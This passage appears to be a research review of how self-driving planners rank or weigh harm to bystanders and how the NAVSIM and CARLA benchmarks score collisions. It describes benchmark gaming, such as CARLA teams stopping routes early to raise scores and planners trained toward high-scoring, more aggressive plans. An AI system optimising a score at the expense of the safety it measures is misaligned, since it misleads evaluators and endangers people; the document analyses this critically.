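| Manoeuvre | Energy transferred to people | Energy of hitting objects | Distance over the lane line | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane, hitting the child at 25 km/h | 600 J | 0 | 0 | 8 s |
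| Steer into the bollard at 20 km/h | 0 | 31,000 J | 0.5 m | 9 s |
| Swerve widely round the child | 0 | 0 | 1.5 m | 1 s |
| Brake and steer closely round the child | 0 | 0 | 1.0 m | 4 s |

The planner works through the columns from left to right. The first column rules out braking in lane, and the second rules out hitting the bollard. On the third, the planner chooses the last manoeuvre because it crosses the line by less, even though it takes three seconds longer. Time would matter only if two manoeuvres tied on everything else. If oncoming traffic blocked the other lane, the car would hit the bollard, however expensive the bollard was. Under graded penalties, the choice would depend on the number of points assigned to each joule, metre and second.

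In the formal definition, one outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly. So a gain on a lower rule can never make up for a breach of a higher one.

A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked against each other. In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car comes up behind an obstacle. Not getting stuck ranks highest and taking a short path ranks lowest. Staying in lane and keeping clear of the obstacle rank between those two, but not against each other. Squeezing past inside the lane and swinging wide are both better than stopping, but neither ranks above the other. A regulator could leave that choice to manufacturers. Censi and colleagues prove that later designers can't overturn a strict preference already in the rulebook if they only rank unranked pairs, merge rules of equal rank, or add new rules at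 the bottom. Merging can mean adding two rules together with weights, so penalties within a rank can still be graded.

In 2019, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in around a dozen priority levels. They considered only the top priority, human safety, to be beyond discussion.

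The order of the remaining rules can matter a great deal, as one of Censi and colleagues' planning tests shows. They gave the planner false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it had to hit one. With a single collision rule based on impact speed, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave the car more room to slow down. When they ranked avoiding at-fault collisions above avoiding collisions that other people cause, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

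Under the second ranking, the car would choose a harder crash over being at fault. If the road user on the wrong side were a cyclist, a car that ranked fault first would hit the cyclist rather than scrape an oncoming van. Putting bystanders first therefore requires ranking injury above fault.

### Relaxing rules from the bottom up

Working out steering and braking commands is harder than choosing from a list. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that works them out using barrier functions, which safety filters also use. The controller first searches for commands that keep every rule. If there are none, it drops the lowest-ranked group of rules and searches again. If that fails, it drops the next group instead, then both together, and so on up the ranking.

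In the child's case, the controller would first give up progress, but the car can't stop in time. Giving up only lane-keeping also fails if the car has to slow down to steer that sharply. Giving up both lets the car steer round the child, so the controller never tests hitting the bollard. It would give up the rule about people only after all eight combinations of the lower rules had failed. The number of combinations doubles with each added rank, so a rulebook with a dozen ranks has 4,096.

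The ranking is less strict than it looks, however. Once the controller has given up several rules, it minimises a weighted sum of their squared breaches, with larger weights for higher ranks. It can therefore accept a small breach of a higher rule among them to greatly reduce the breach of a lower one, which a rulebook is supposed to prevent.

In one simulated test, a pedestrian had just got out of a parked vehicle in the car's path. The controller stopped the car behind the vehicle, which broke only the minimum-speed rule. This was correct under the ranking, but Xiao and colleagues thought it might not be desirable. They sensibly overrode their own ranking by relaxing the lane-keeping and comfort rules as well, and the car drove round the vehicle. nuTonomy's rule against getting stuck, which ranks above lane-keeping, would have produced the same behaviour without manual intervention.

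### When one chance in ten billion decides

Strict ranking runs into its most serious trouble when outcomes are uncertain, as they nearly always are. Suppose a car can pass 100 metres of parked vans at any of these speeds, with invented risks:

| Speed | Chance of hitting someone | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h | 1.0 in a billion | 24 s |
| 20 km/h | 1.1 in a billion | 18 s |
| 30 km/h | 3 in a billion | 12 s |
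| 50 km/h | 20 in a billion | 7 s |

If not hitting people ranks first, the car must choose 15 km/h over 20 km/h even if the higher speed adds only one chance in ten billion of hitting someone. It would choose a still lower speed if that were an option. Two estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, so the top rule decides almost every choice and the designer could delete the others. A difference this small is also far below the error in any real estimate, so the car would often be responding to noise.

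Xiao and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they used their ranking to pass or fail finished drives. A drive failed if the controller could find one that was even slightly better. They expected this test to fail too many drives in practice and suggested adding a "provisional pass" that would trigger a closer look.

The usual fix is to ignore small differences. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers learning systems in general, describes two ways to do this. An absolute threshold accepts every action that meets a set standard. With a limit of 5 in a billion, 15, 20 and 30 km/h all pass, and the car drives at 30, the fastest of them. Slack accepts every action within a set margin of the best one. With a margin of 0.5 in a billion, only 15 and 20 km/h pass, and the car drives at 20.

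Like any probability limit, the threshold ignores differences between risks that fall below it. It also fails when a child is already in the road and every option exceeds the limit, whereas slack always leaves at least the safest option. But a designer who applies slack to pairs of options can create a circular ranking. For example, three plans might have risks of 1, 1.8 and 2.6 in a billion, with each plan quicker than the one before. If differences below 1 in a billion count as ties, the second plan ranks above the first and the third above the second, because each is quicker. But the first ranks above the third, because it is safer by 1.6 in a billion. The designer can avoid this by comparing every plan with the safest one.

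*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes, including how other road users may respond to the car. The paper proves that the resulting preferences can't be circular. This consistency is useful, but a tiny difference in risk can still decide which option the car prefers. A designer who wants to prevent this has to say how much extra risk is too little to matter, which already involves weighing the rules against each other.

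### Weighing each person's risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, weigh openly. Their planner generates many possible paths and calculates a risk for each person on each path, by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. A 2% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5 is a risk of 0.01. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm runs from 0 to 1:

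*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*ₐ))

Here Δ*v* is the change in speed that the impact would cause, which is larger for the lighter party. The constants come from American crash records, and *c*ₐ depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. The formula has one version for people inside vehicles and another for people without that protection. Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age and sex, and they don't count damage to property.

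The planner then combines five principles:

- Keep the average risk low.
- Keep the differences between people's risks small.
- Keep the worst harm that anyone could suffer low, even if it is unlikely.
- Count less of the risk to people who are responsible for it.
- Reject any path above a maximum acceptable risk, if a path below it exists.

The last principle amounts to a ranking. As long as acceptable paths exist, the planner weighs risk against comfort and travel time. When none exist, it considers only risk.

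The other principles can conflict. Suppose a cyclist faces a risk of 0.04 and an oncoming driver faces none. The average is 0.02 and the difference is 0.04, for a total of 0.06. If the car moves over, the driver's risk rises to 0.03 and the cyclist's stays at 0.04. The average rises to 0.035, but the difference falls to 0.01, for a total of 0.045. With equal weights, and the worst possible harm unchanged, the planner scores the second path as better although it endangers the driver and helps nobody. A smaller weight on equality would fix this case.

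The responsibility principle can disadvantage bystanders because it gives less weight, though never zero, to a pedestrian who breaks a traffic rule, even a child. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that the software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger. They also assign every motor vehicle a small share of responsibility because of its mass, which favours pedestrians.

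The researchers compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. All three drove 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others built to be dangerous. The researchers weighted the principles equally, except for responsibility, which they switched off because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car.

In the 100 highest risks for each group, Geisslinger and colleagues' ethical planner reduced the risk to vulnerable road users by more than it increased the risk to the car. Vulnerable road users still faced more risk than the car did, because a collision would hurt them more. In the simulated crashes, the harm to vulnerable road users was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of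 crashes. The evidence that the planner redistributes predicted risk is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it prevents injuries to cyclists and pedestrians is weak.

### Risk as other people see it

A driver who has the car in a blind spot can't predict what it will do next, and so is in more danger than the car would estimate from its own perspective alone. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, built a planner that calculates risk using both how uncertain the car is about each road user's next move and how uncertain that road user is about the car's.

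They criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for treating risk as the same from every side. The criticism is only partly fair, since the earlier harm formula already gives a pedestrian and a car very different results for the same collision, though it leaves out what other people can see.

The new planner has an egoistic setting that counts only the car's risk, an altruistic one that counts only everyone else's, and a collective one that averages the two. Tolksdorf and colleagues tested it in 683 simulated scenarios at a T-junction, at a merge and on an American highway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the others, using three levels of uncertainty for the other road users.

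Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. It also changed how the car merged. The car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict it well, and otherwise slowed down and waited for a larger one.

The altruistic setting, which sounds closest to putting bystanders first, had the worst overall result. It put the car at much more risk without consistently lowering other people's risk far below the collective level. This may be partly because of the planner's design. When it assesses risk from another road user's perspective, it treats that person's predicted path as exact, so the altruistic setting ignores the uncertainty in the car's prediction. A planner could give bystanders more weight and still account for that uncertainty, so the result is only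 a weak argument against giving bystanders priority. It is, however, a reason not to ignore risk as assessed from the car's perspective.

The other road users in these simulations never reacted to the car, and Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty about them by hand. A real car would have to estimate whether a cyclist had noticed it.

### Braking between two vehicles

Braking as hard as possible protects whatever is ahead, but it can get the car hit from behind. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) studied three vehicles in a line that signal one another by radio when they brake. The first brakes as hard as it can, the third does the same after a delay, and software controls how the middle one brakes.

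In one set-up, three vehicles are travelling 7 metres apart. The first and third are moving at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², while the middle one is moving at 18 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s². The middle vehicle starts braking after 0.5 seconds and the third after 0.8 seconds. If the middle vehicle brakes fully, the third hits it at a relative speed of about 19 km/h. If it brakes at about 5.2 m/s², which uses nearly all the room ahead, the relative speed at impact is only about 7 km/h, although the impact may push the middle vehicle into the first.

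Wang and colleagues measure the harm in a collision by the square of the difference in speed, and assign more of it to the lighter vehicle. They compared full braking with the best constant braking rate and with a learned method that can vary the braking from moment to moment. The software predicts the harm from the learned method and uses the constant rate instead if that would cause less harm. The table gives results for 10,000 random scenarios with gaps of 5 to 10 metres.

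| How the middle vehicle brakes | Scenarios with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| As hard as possible | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| At the best constant rate | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| By the learned method, with the constant rate as a fallback (two versions) | 59.0% and 59.7% | 5.7 and 5.6 |

The fallback reduced harm in a separate test with a network that hadn't finished training. The learned method alone did more harm on average than the constant rate (12.2 against 9.9), but combining the two did less than either (7.4).

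This formula includes only harm to vehicles. If the first vehicle braked because a pedestrian was crossing, a gentle bump from behind could push it into the pedestrian, and the formula would count only the bump. To protect bystanders, the method would need to include anyone in front of the line of vehicles. It would also need every vehicle to report its position, speed and braking ability, which an old car or a bicycle can't do.

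### Fifteen points for a pedestrian, ten for a car

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a simulated car with a reward function that subtracts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 10 for hitting another vehicle, and 15 for leaving the road. The car gains 25 points for arriving.

The extra 5 points rank vulnerable road users only slightly above vehicles. Going by these numbers alone, a car that must otherwise hit another vehicle should accept up to a two-thirds chance of hitting a pedestrian instead. Steering onto an empty verge carries the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian. On the test that Knox and colleagues apply to reward functions, and ignoring the smaller rewards along the way, driving scores better than staying parked unless the car hits a pedestrian on more than five drives in eight.

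Li and Okhrin don't rely on these penalties alone. They add a separate limit on expected risk, built from the first three principles of Geisslinger and colleagues, and training adjusts the price of exceeding it. They also make the system practise more on rare dangerous moments. The car trained on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo vehicles, and they tested it on 75 others. These are the average risks under the strictest limit:

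| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on risk | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Limit on the car's own risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Limit based on everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Even the selfish limit cut the risk to others by three quarters, because a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also avoids hitting other people. Counting everyone's risk reduced the risk to others further. In one scenario, the car that did so stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic, while the other versions tried to overtake. But the results varied so much between scenarios that the gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. With the loosest limit, the selfish car had the lower risk to itself.

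Every version had the same collision penalties, so the experiment can't show whether a penalty of 15 points rather than 10 protected anyone. The risk limit treats all road users equally, though Li and Okhrin mention giving vulnerable road users extra weight as a possible change.

### The cyclist with the helmet

If a car that minimises expected harm must hit someone, it will, other things being equal, hit whoever is best protected. Suppose it must hit one of two cyclists, and the estimated harm is 0.3 for the one wearing a helmet and 0.5 for the other. It hits the cyclist with the helmet, so that person's sensible precaution ends up protecting someone who didn't take it.

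The three fairness terms in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner don't protect the helmeted cyclist here, because hitting that cyclist gives the lower average risk, the smaller difference in risk between the two people, and the less serious worst case.

Designers can reply that the car needn't take helmets into account. The harm formula has no entry for them, so two cyclists hit in the same way get the same score. But if the car then picks one at random, the average harm rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Most people would probably accept that to avoid penalising helmets, much as lawmakers accept some loss when they forbid cars to choose by age.

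The formula also treats a car's mass as protection. If a 1,500-kilogram car must hit another car head-on, the crash would change the other car's speed by 60% of the combined speed if it weighed 1,000 kilograms, but only 43% if it weighed 2,000, so the planner would choose the heavier car. That seems easier to defend than penalizing someone for wearing a helmet, because a heavy car puts other people in more danger and a helmet doesn't. A designer who wants to protect vulnerable road users would also move risk from cyclists to people in cars. The objection is strongest when the formula counts precautions that do no harm to others, and designers can meet it by leaving those out.

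A ranking can avoid the problem if its top rule uses a coarse measure, such as the energy transferred in a collision. That energy is the same for two similar cyclists whether or not they wear helmets, so the choice between them would depend on a lower rule, such as staying in lane. If the top rule measured expected injury instead, a strict ranking would be worse than weighing the rules against each other, because even the slightest benefit from a helmet would determine which cyclist the vehicle hit.

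A planner that could tell which cyclists wore helmets might pass a little closer to them on every trip, so this problem matters even though a car will hardly ever have to choose between two cyclists.

### Estimates in the last second

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in a second. In that time the planner has to estimate who is in the way, how fast they are moving, and where and at what angle the car would hit them. Suppose it estimates a harm of 0.30 for one manoeuvre and 0.35 for another, and each estimate is typically wrong by 0.2. If the errors are random and independent, the planner picks the worse manoeuvre about 43% of the time, compared with 50% if it chose at random.

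Geisslinger and colleagues concede much of this. Their probabilities account only for uncertainty about where other people will move, not for errors in detecting them. They say that the model covers some extreme cases inadequately, and that any bias in it carries over into the car's decisions. Bias is more worrying than random error because it would harm the same kind of person every time.

They reply that perfect solutions will probably never exist, and that this shouldn't stop anyone from starting. A better reply is that the planner can usually rank two harms correctly when the difference between them is large, even if its estimates are poor. With the same errors, it ranks harms of 0.1 and 0.6 in the wrong order only about 4% of the time. The software can therefore usually tell a bruised passenger from a badly injured child, but it shouldn't swerve from one cyclist towards another for a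 difference of 0.05.

Much of the benefit of weighing risks also comes earlier, when the car still has time to act. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would exceed the acceptable risk, a decision that doesn't depend on a last-second guess. Once a collision is certain, the European rule on mitigation may let the car favour braking over other manoeuvres, which it can do without identifying who is in front.

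### Who sets the order

Both ranking and weighing require someone to choose the order or the weights. Censi and colleagues want national and global regulations to set the safety and liability priorities after a public debate. Geisslinger and colleagues want all road users to agree on the weights. Surveys of moral opinion offer limited help because most people seem to have no firm view on whether to save one passenger or one pedestrian.

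*Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) proposes that governments, with advice from citizens and industry, write "ethical goal functions", which are formulas for what a vehicle should achieve. These could differ between regions and change over time. A car could then break a traffic rule when doing so lowered the overall risk, such as by exceeding the speed limit or mounting the pavement. German law requires the car to stop safely instead.

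Human drivers already use this kind of discretion, and police overlook many small breaches. But Reed and colleagues also point out that other people rely on cars to be predictable. They cite a finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind, probably partly because of where and when they stopped. A person pushing a pram along a pavement relies on cars staying off it, and gets no warning when a car's formula leads it to mount the kerb. If governments allow cars onto the pavement, they could rank the reasons for doing so as well as weigh them, so that a car may mount the kerb to avoid hitting someone but never to save time, and only where its sensors show that nobody is there.

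## How do benchmarks score a collision?

A benchmark is a fixed set of driving situations with a formula that scores how well a system handles them. Whoever writes the formula must again choose between absolute rules and graded penalties. Research groups use the results to show whose system drives best, and some train their systems on the formula, so the choice also affects how later systems drive.

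Two widely used benchmarks, NAVSIM and CARLA, penalize collisions differently. Hitting a pedestrian reduces the score for a NAVSIM scene to zero but only halves the score for a CARLA route.

### NAVSIM's formula

In the benchmark that *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced, a driving system receives camera images and other sensor data from a real moment in traffic and plans the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that plan while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. The score for the scene is

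NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

which papers usually multiply by 100. The terms are:

- **NC**, no at-fault collision: 0 if the car hits a road user, 0.5 if it hits one static object such as a traffic cone, and otherwise 1.
- **DAC**, drivable-area compliance: 0 if any corner of the car leaves the lanes, intersections and parking areas, and otherwise 1.
- **TTC**, time to collision: 1 if the car always stays more than 0.9 seconds from contact, and otherwise 0.
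- **EP**, progress along the route: a share, from 0 to 1, of what a rule-based planner with full knowledge of the scene could safely cover.
- **C**, comfort: 1 if acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) stay within limits, and otherwise 0.

Within a scene, the first two terms work like hard constraints, and the other three are graded. The drivable-area term doesn't allow for some emergencies. A car that puts a wheel on an empty verge to avoid a child scores zero, the same as a car that hits the child.

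The time-to-collision term can miss a danger just beyond the four seconds. If a plan ends with the car travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing 13 metres ahead, contact is 0.94 seconds away, yet the car gets full marks. It would need 16 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s².

### What counts as the car's fault

*Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of at-fault collision. The car is at fault if it hits something stationary, if its front hits anything, or if its side hits something while the car is in an intersection or straddling lanes. Other collisions carry no penalty, including some hits from behind and any collision while the car is standing still.

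The reason is mostly practical. Recorded traffic can't react, so if the car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the vehicle behind may drive into it, and it would be unfair to blame the planner for that.

This test of fault depends on geometry and ignores traffic law. If a child runs out against a red light and the front of the car hits them, the car is at fault. That protects careless bystanders better than a legal test would. But a car that stays in its lane and brushes a moving cyclist with its side is not at fault. It would probably lose its time-to-collision points but could still score up to 58 out of 100. The rule also does little to discourage braking so abruptly that someone runs into the back of the car, although rear-end collisions have been a problem for automated cars on real roads.

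### The human driver's mistakes

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2 of the benchmark. It adds two multipliers, for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights, and includes lane keeping and a second comfort check in the weighted average. It also tests the system in two stages, first on the recorded scene and then on computer-generated images of the road from slightly different positions, as if the car had drifted or sped up. The final score multiplies the results of the two stages. Other vehicles now react to the car, but pedestrians still follow their recorded paths.

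Version 2 also waives a penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule in the same scene. Sometimes the human had a good reason, such as crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, and sometimes the labels in the data are wrong. *CLOVER* (2026), which presents a planner trained for the benchmark, describes this waiver as a way to reduce false-positive penalties.

The filter also covers collisions, so in principle a system could hit someone without penalty because a human driver had done so. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, since people don't always drive safely. This hardly matters for collisions on the standard test scenes, where the human drivers' collision score is 100.0.

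The first version of the evaluator handled the filter incorrectly, and the official leaderboard later adopted a fix. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks scores from before the fix with an asterisk, which is sensible because the fix changed scores a lot. *Vault* (Xing, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same planner scores 88.3 with the original evaluator and 91.2 with the corrected one, and notes that the 2.9 points don't reflect better driving. The fix can also change how planners rank. In *Vault*'s table, the planner DiffusionDrive trails its successor by 84.7 to 85.5 under the original evaluator but leads it by 88.2 to 87.5 under the corrected one.

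### CARLA's driving score

CARLA is a simulator in which a car drives whole routes through virtual traffic. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the score starts as the percentage of the route the car completes. Each collision multiplies the score by 0.50 if the car hits a pedestrian, 0.60 if it hits another vehicle, or 0.65 if it hits a static object. Running a red light multiplies the score by 0.70.

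Some teams found that they could score higher by stopping before the end of the route. Suppose a car hits another vehicle once in every fifth of the route. If it finishes, it scores 100 × 0.6⁵, or about 8. If it stops at 40%, after two collisions, it scores 40 × 0.6², or about 14. CARLA announced a new formula, effective March 2025, because participants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving.

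CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* adds up the infractions before applying them:

score = route completion / (1 + weighted number of infractions)

A collision with a pedestrian has a weight of 1.0, one with a vehicle 0.70 and one with a static object 0.60. The car in the example now scores 22 for finishing and 17 for stopping, so it should keep going to maximize its score.

A worse side effect of version 2.1, however, is that a car that hits people at a steady rate always scores higher the further it drives. Suppose a car hits one pedestrian in each tenth of the route. If it stops after the first collision, it scores 5 under either formula. If it finishes the route and hits nine more people, it scores 0.1 under the old formula and 9 under the new one. CARLA removed an incentive to stop early, even though a dangerous car should stop early.

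Both formulas can give a car a higher score for hitting a pedestrian than for stopping. A car that completes the route and hits one pedestrian scores 50, while a car that stops at 40% without hitting anyone scores 40. A car that has driven 40% of the route without an infraction therefore gains 10 points by finishing it, even if it is certain to hit exactly one pedestrian on the way. A clean run has to cover more than half the route to outscore a complete run that hits one pedestrian.

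Driving slowly can also lose more points than hitting a pedestrian. CARLA compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic after each quarter of the route. The largest penalty at each check is a factor of 0.7 in version 2.0 and a weight of 0.4 in version 2.1. A car that creeps along the whole route without hitting anyone could therefore score as little as 24 in version 2.0 or 38 in version 2.1, compared with 50 for a car that keeps up with traffic but hits a pedestrian.

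### The same outcomes under three formulas

The table assumes that the car does everything else perfectly.

| Outcome | NAVSIM version 1 | CARLA 2.0 | CARLA 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Hits a moving car head-on | 0 | 60 | 58.8 |
| Hits a wall or other fixed object | 29, or 0 if the car leaves the road first | 65 | 62.5 |
| No collision, 40% of the progress | 75 | 40 | 40 |
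| No collision, no progress | 58 | 0 | 0 |

NAVSIM scores hitting the wall below 50 because a car that hits something must first have been less than 0.9 seconds from it. The car therefore loses its time-to-collision points and half of the remaining points.

A car that stays parked scores higher in NAVSIM than one that hits anything listed in the table, but in CARLA it scores lower than all the cars that hit something. The comparison isn't quite fair to CARLA, because NAVSIM covers only four seconds. Waiting that long isn't a mistake, whereas a car that never finishes a route is useless. But a useless car is still better than one that runs people over, and CARLA's formula gives it a lower score.

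### The victim and the speed

NAVSIM gives a car a score of zero whether it hits a child or dents another car. Dauner and colleagues group vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles together as "vulnerable agents", and results tables usually have a single collision column for all of them. A new system could therefore hit more cyclists than the last one and still get a better collision score, as long as it had fewer collisions overall.

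CARLA's collision penalty depends slightly on what the vehicle hits. Under version 2.1, hitting a pedestrian instead of a wall lowers the score by a further 12.5 points, which is less than the penalty for running a stop sign. The list of penalties has no entry for cyclists, who presumably count as vehicles.

Neither benchmark's collision penalty depends on impact speed. A car that brakes from 50 to 10 km/h before it hits someone gets the same penalty as a car that doesn't brake at all. The European regulation gives a car credit for slowing down before it hits a hidden pedestrian, but a system trained on either benchmark's formula gets no direct reward for doing so once a collision is certain. Measuring the energy transferred to the person, as Censi and colleagues suggest for their rulebooks, would fix this.

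### How averaging turns a rule into a price

NAVSIM's collision rule is absolute within each scene, but averaging about 12,000 scenes turns it into a graded penalty. A scene can't score less than zero, so killing a pedestrian in one scene lowers the final score by at most 0.008 points. If a system makes one percentage point more progress in every scene, its average rises by 5/12 of a point, enough to offset about 50 scenes in which it hits someone.

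The same thing happens in CARLA, where a car that hits one pedestrian in 100 otherwise perfect routes scores 99.5.

Easy scenes further reduce the effect of collisions on a benchmark's score. Dauner and colleagues tested a program that ignores its surroundings and drives straight ahead at a constant speed. It scored 78.7 on unselected recordings, because most driving is uneventful. *NAVSIM* therefore removes the scenes that this program handles well, and the program scored 20.6 on the remaining test scenes.

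The best current systems nearly match the human drivers in the recordings. The table shows version 1 results. The last column, an estimate from the collision scores, is a range because a collision with a static object is penalized half as much as one with a road user.

| Driver | Total score | Collision score | Progress | Scenes with an at-fault collision, out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.8 | 100.0 | 87.5 | None |
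| Vault | 94.6 | 99.0 | 92.9 | 120 to 240 |
| CLOVER | 94.5 | 99.1 | 91.7 | 110 to 220 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 99.0 | 90.0 | 120 to 240 |
| Code WAM | 93.6 | 99.6 | 90.2 | 50 to 100 |

The figures for Vault, CLOVER, DrivoR and the human drivers come from a comparison by Xing and colleagues, who developed the Vault planner. *Driving on Registers* (2026) introduced DrivoR and describes its performance as close to human. The results in the last row are from *Code WAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

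*S2Planner* (2026) warns against rebuilding a total score from column averages, because the multipliers are applied scene by scene. The averages do work for the human drivers, since no multiplier ever lowers their score, and they give a total of (5 × 100 + 5 × 87.5 + 2 × 99.9) / 12, or 94.8. The human drivers lose almost all their points for progress (the 87.5), because they don't go as far in four seconds as the reference planner could. Vault makes up nearly all the difference by driving further, even though it has at-fault collisions in at least 1% of scenes.

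Code WAM has the fewest collisions of the four systems and the lowest total. A reader who cares most about bystanders would rank it first.

The human drivers' record is perfect partly because the benchmark leaves out scenes in which the human scored below 80. On unselected recordings their collision score was 99.4, and Dauner and colleagues attribute many of the failures to errors in the data. The systems' collisions also come from difficult scenes with traffic that can't react, so they can't be converted into a crash rate for real roads.

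The harder test in version 2, navhard, leaves more room for improvement. In March 2026 a rule-based planner that knows the true position of everything around it had the top score, 56.6. DrivoR, which relies on cameras, came second with 54.5. Its collision score was 99.1 in the recorded scenes but 92.3 from the shifted positions, so it is much worse at avoiding people once it has strayed from the path a human took. Chen and colleagues report 50.6 for Code WAM.

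Cao and colleagues discourage researchers from publishing version 2 scores on the easier scenes without the second stage, but many publish them anyway. Vault's 91.2 and Code WAM's 92.1 are two such scores.

### Training to the test

Xing and colleagues trained Vault partly to imitate its own plans, storing each one that earned full marks from the official scorer. Full marks require maximum progress, so many of these plans went further than the human driver had. In two of the illustrated test scenes, Vault overtook on the right where the human had stayed behind the vehicle in front.

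Without the stored plans, progress fell from 92.9 to 91.8 and the collision score from 99.0 to 98.7, so the method made the car faster and slightly safer by this measure. But training it to imitate just one high-scoring plan per scene raised progress to 93.0 and lowered the collision score to 98.3.

In *FlowR2A*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why high scores can lead to close calls. Their system learns to produce a plan that matches a requested score. The highest-scoring plans often lie at the edge of what the safety rules allow, because a car makes the most progress there. When the researchers requested higher scores, the system became more aggressive and its results got worse. They improved it by giving it information on how close each plan came to a collision at every moment, instead of only whether the plan passed the 0.9-second limit.

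The limit contributes to the problem because a car that stays 0.91 seconds from contact scores the same as one that stays 5 seconds away. Leaving more room does not improve the score. Hao's robot arm took its corners tightly for the same reason.

### Do the scores predict safety?

The evidence so far compares one simulation with another. *NAVSIM* tested 151 planners in a closed-loop simulator, where the car keeps replanning as it drives and small errors can build up. NAVSIM's score agreed with the closed-loop results better than older measures, though according to the paper, a high score doesn't always mean good closed-loop driving. Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 83 planners. Version 2 explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single-stage test.

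These correlations are strong, but NAVSIM's formula is a faster version of the one that scores the closed-loop simulation, and both combine collisions, progress and comfort in similar ways. The correlations are good evidence that NAVSIM can substitute for the slower simulation, but very little evidence that either measures safety. Cao and colleagues don't claim any correlation with real driving.

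*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the individual terms using published results for eight systems on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA with similar multipliers for collisions. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both benchmarks rank the systems in the same order.

| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with the Bench2Drive driving score |
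|---|---|
| Total score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Collisions | 0.45 |

These correlations don't show that avoiding collisions matters less than making progress. Progress should predict the driving score, because the score starts from the share of the route completed. The eight collision scores also lie between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little variation to correlate, and with eight systems a correlation of 0.45 could easily be due to chance.

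SafeDrive, the system with the best collision score, came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but their own data make that doubtful. They used a version of the Bench2Drive rules that reports slow driving separately from the driving score, and two of the systems that moved ahead of SafeDrive on Bench2Drive had made less progress than it did on NAVSIM. Timeouts may have contributed, but there was probably another cause too.

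*BLUE* (2026), which tests a driving model on NAVSIM and three CARLA benchmarks, notes that NAVSIM doesn't capture long interactions with other road users or errors that accumulate. A system can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. *PlanWAM* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a NAVSIM score of 93.8 for a planner that scored 38.7 in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator it hadn't been trained for. The two benchmarks use different formulas, so the 55-point difference isn't meaningful by itself, but it is a good reason not to read 93.8 as "94% safe".

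None of these studies compares benchmark scores with crashes on real roads. Xing and colleagues, whose system almost matches the human score, say that such scores don't prove a system behaves safely in real traffic.

### Why combine everything in one number?

Combining measures into a single score has advantages. A benchmark that counted only collisions would give a parked car a top score. Many researchers previously used a worse measure, the distance between a plan and the path a human had taken. A safe plan lost points if it passed an obstacle on the other side from the human, and a plan that hit a cyclist could score well if it stayed close to the human's path. Wang and colleagues found no significant relationship between this distance and closed-loop driving performance in seven systems.

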